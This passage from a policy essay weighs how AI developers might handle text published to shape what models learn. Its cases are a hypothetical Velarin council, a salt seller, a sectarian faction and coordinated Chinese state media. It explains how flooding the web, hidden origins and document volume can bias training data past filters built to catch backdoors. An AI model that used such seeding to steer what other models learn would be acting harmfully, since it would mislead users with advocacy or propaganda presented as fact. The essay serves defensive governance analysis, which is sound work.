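A policy designed only for the Velarin council would probably fail as soon as someone else used it, so the policies below have to cover four publishers.

- **The council** publishes its 2,000 signed documents and says that it hopes AI models will learn from them.
- **A state** coordinates its news. The example is China, whose scripted and curated articles matched 3.1 million documents in the open corpus CulturaX.
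- **A company** sells jars of "Velarin blessing salt" by mail. Its 400 signed promotional pages say that the salt clears a home of bad energy.
- **A faction**, the upper-valley congregations, includes a third of all Velarin. It publishes 600 documents as "the Velarin faith", which say that anyone who skips the autumn washing is no longer Velarin. Most Velarin reject this.

All four may believe what they publish. None uses a hidden trigger, so a filter that catches only backdoors would let all their data through.

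### Treat all public text alike

Under the first policy, a developer applies the same filters to every public page, regardless of who wrote it or why. The best argument for this policy is that nearly all writing aims to influence somebody. A developer that sorted authors by motive would have to judge millions of websites in hundreds of languages, and would make many political decisions that nobody outside the company could see. Equal treatment also protects people who can't safely identify themselves, such as a Velarin woman with hostile neighbours. The policy would be easy to adopt because it is close to what developers do now.

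The weakness is that the amount of text then matters a great deal. The state's 3.1 million documents far outnumber anything its critics publish in some languages. Even the salt company could have more pages about the washing than the council does. If its pages pass the filters at the same rate as the council's, about 54 will reach the model, while the council might have 270 documents in the corpus but only 30 that explain the washing. Quality filters may score advertising lower, but the company could offset that by hiring a good writer.

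The faction would get about 80 documents through, with nothing to tell the model that they represent a minority.

### Discount text written to influence models

The case for a discount is that if publishers learn that flooding the web changes what chatbots write, more of them will do it, and the web will get worse for human readers too. Hendrix reported that the researchers who studied Chinese state media want developers to pay closer attention to what enters their training data.

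A developer can usually tell what an author is trying to do only if the author says so. The council states its aim, so the developer would give its archive less weight. The Chinese government apparently wrote its scripts for human readers, so under a literal reading of the rule the scripts would keep their full weight. The company would say that its pages are for customers, and the faction would say that it is preaching. The policy would penalise only the publisher that was open about its purpose, and the council would have good reason to delete its statement.

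A narrower rule makes more sense. Developers could discount text that hides its origin, such as articles by invented authors or the same script on hundreds of apparently unrelated sites. This fits the earlier tests for poisoning, which depend on deception. But the rule is hard to apply to the state, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Developers would have to find the rest by searching for shared wording, as Waight and colleagues did. That search would also flag every teacher and walking guide who had quoted the council's explanation of the washing, so someone would need to check the results before removing anything.

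### Accept seeded text through a declared channel

A developer could invite communities to submit text openly. With each submission, the community would state who wrote and approved the text, whom those people represent, and which claims others dispute. The developer would check the publisher's identity and keep these details attached to the text during training.

*Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper from Open Future and the Open Source Initiative, recommends much of what is needed: standards for recording where data came from, ways for communities to signal how others may use it, and stewards, which are institutions that act as intermediaries between data holders and developers. A university library could act as steward for the Velarin.

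The main attraction is that honest disclosure would finally help the publisher. In small-model experiments, models learned more from useful text when it carried a source label, and the labels also gave users some control over the output. A developer could also add the submissions late in training, when text has more effect. A thousand collections as large as the council's would total 2 billion tokens, or about 2% of a midtraining mixture like Ai2's. The Velarin share of that mixture would be a hundred times its share of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

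A channel can't replace the ordinary crawl, because most site owners will never register. The state could submit its official news under its own name and leave the millions of copies elsewhere undeclared. The salt company would apply too, unless the channel accepted only a community's account of its own practices. The faction could register, but only as the upper-valley congregations. If it objected that it was the only true Velarin faith, a developer could record that claim without putting it in the name field.

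### Leave training alone and rely on retrieval

The fourth policy is to make no special arrangements for training and let chatbots find community accounts by live search and name the source in their answers. Corrections then take days to appear, and readers can see whose account they are reading. The policy suits small subjects well, since one good page can fill a data void. It also saves the developer from setting up an administrative process for text that might have no measurable effect on the model's weights.

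Under this policy, the council's page would do well whenever the chatbot searched. The chatbot would attribute the salt company's claims to a company that sells salt, which is about right. Attribution would work less well for the faction, because an answer that begins "According to the Velarin faith" names the source accurately but still misleads the reader.

The state loses least under this policy. A citation may make readers wary of one of its sites, but what the model learned from 3.1 million documents remains in the weights and can shape how it summarises every other source. The policy also does nothing for people who use a model without search. The EU template leaves out text that a model uses only while answering. The European Commission acknowledges that such text may strongly influence the output, but disclosing it is voluntary.

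### How the policies compare

| Case | Treat all text alike | Discount text meant to influence models | Declared channel, plus the ordinary crawl | Retrieval with attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council's archive | Admits it, with little effect | Discounts it, because the council states its aim | Admits it with a label | Shows it under the council's name |
| A state's coordinated news | Admits it in bulk | Admits most of it | Labels official submissions; copies still enter | Names state sites, but the effect of training remains |
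| A company's promotional pages | Admits them | Admits them unless the company states such an aim | Refuses them a place; web copies still enter | Shows them as the seller's claims |
| A faction publishing as the whole | Admits it as an account of the whole | Admits it | Admits it under a narrower name | Shows it under the name it chose |

None of the four policies stops coordinated state news. A developer that wants to address it will need to work separately on particular languages and subjects, including by finding more independent text.

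For everything else, developers should probably keep the crawl open to all, discount text that conceals its origin, and name sources in answers. A declared channel is also worth trying on a small scale. Discounting text merely because its author hopes to influence models is the one policy that seems clearly wrong, since it is unlikely to catch anyone who keeps that aim quiet.

### Would states and lobbies gain more than communities?

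Any channel that accepts the council needs a rule for accepting others, and governments and industry groups have staff to fill in the forms. But a fixed size limit would make the channel much less useful to them than to the council. The council's 2,000 documents would multiply the number of pages about the Velarin by 7.7, whereas 2,000 more would add less than 0.1% to the state's 3.1 million. Since recall rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents, the small publisher gets nearly all the benefit.

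This reply is convincing for large states but weak for lobbies. An industry group defending an obscure chemical is in the same position as the Velarin: little competing text exists, so a few hundred documents could matter. Limiting the channel to a community's own beliefs, practices and history would exclude documents about the chemical. It wouldn't exclude a lobby that set up a friendly "community" to speak for it, so someone would have to check who pays for the submissions, and some front groups would still get through.

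### Who can pass a provenance check?

The council has a web editor, parish registers and a postal address. A group that meets in private homes may have none of these, and a persecuted group may have good reason not to give its address to a foreign company. A steward such as a library or museum could vouch for a group without publishing its members' names. But stewards have interests too, so if the only university in the region belongs to the neighbouring church, the Velarin should be able to choose a different steward.

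Developers can limit the damage by giving unregistered pages the same chance of being used as they have now, so that a group that can't register is no worse off in absolute terms. But if the council registers and a dissenting village doesn't, the council's account will still gain influence relative to the village's. Developers could reduce this effect by requiring stewards to ask, before submitting a collection, whether other groups within the tradition want to contribute.

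### What a cap would do

A cap on how much text any one source can supply, intended to prevent flooding, can restrict a small community more than a state even if it applies equally to every source. Suppose a developer lets no source provide more than 25% of the text on a subject. If about 20 outsiders' pages on the Velarin survive the filters, the cap would cut the council's contribution from 270 documents to about seven. The same cap would remove no Chinese state media documents on the leaders and institutions that Waight and colleagues examined, because state media's share never exceeded 24%.

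A cap on the number of documents per publisher is fairer and does little harm, but it does little to limit a publisher whose text other people repost. With a cap of 10,000, the Velarin would keep everything. If a developer treated the state's known sites as one publisher, the roughly 370,000 matching documents on those sites would fall to 10,000. About 2.7 million copies on other websites would remain, so the total would drop by only 12%.

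### Can developers avoid judging doctrine?

Developers can avoid settling most of these disputes. A developer needs to know that the upper-valley congregations say skipping the washing ends a person's membership and that most other Velarin disagree, but not which side is right. The neutrality rules that some companies already give their models support this approach. Developers should accept rival submissions on equal terms and give no group a veto over another's.

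Developers still have to decide whether a group of twelve people counts as a tradition, and whether a short answer should mention a faction at all. Consulting scholars would help with both decisions, but publishing the criteria would help more, because a group that was left out could then challenge them. The closest thing to public criteria at present is a contractor's leaked spreadsheet.

### What to pay for first

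**Attribution in answers** has the best support. It directly addresses the problem of models repeating propaganda or advocacy as fact, it works for all kinds of publisher, and search-based chatbots already do some of it. The drawbacks are longer answers and the extra computing needed to check that each cited page supports the claim, which is necessary because existing citations are often unreliable. Attributing what a model learned in training is harder, because the developer would have to keep source labels through extraction and deduplication. Readers may also ignore attributions, and none of the studies described here tested that.

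**Community-run tests** need little time and money for what they offer. If writing and checking a question takes half an hour, 200 questions would take the council about 100 hours. Asking each question ten times of five models would produce 10,000 answers and cost $50, assuming 500 tokens an answer and a price of $10 per million tokens. A developer could ask one model 200 questions from each of a thousand communities, once per question, for about $1,000. Paying people to judge framing would cost much more than the computing.

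The evidence for tests is indirect but good. Ai2 used benchmarks to help choose its training mixture, so test questions about small traditions could change what a developer collects. The flaws in Iceland's machine-translated tests are a reason to let communities write the questions themselves. To keep the questions out of the training data, a university could hold them and run the tests for the developer. In a divided tradition, each side could write its own set, and the developer could report both scores.

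Without **published source lists**, a community can't tell whether its text was used, though the lists wouldn't improve any answer by themselves. Small developers have shown that detailed disclosure is possible. Large developers that did the same would face more copyright claims, and a full list would also show attackers which websites are worth targeting. A lookup service would reveal less. A website's owner could prove control of the domain and learn how many of its documents the developer crawled and how many it kept. Developers already need such records to process opt-outs, so the extra work should be modest. For the council, learning that 1,900 pages were crawled and 40 kept would be more useful than seeing its name on a list.

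**A declared channel** has the weakest evidence behind it and the highest running cost. If checking one community takes a working day, checking a thousand would take a team of four or five people about a year, not counting appeals. Nobody has tested whether labelled community collections improve a model's descriptions of small traditions. An open developer such as Ai2 could find out by midtraining two copies of a model, one with the collections and one without, and running the communities' tests on both.
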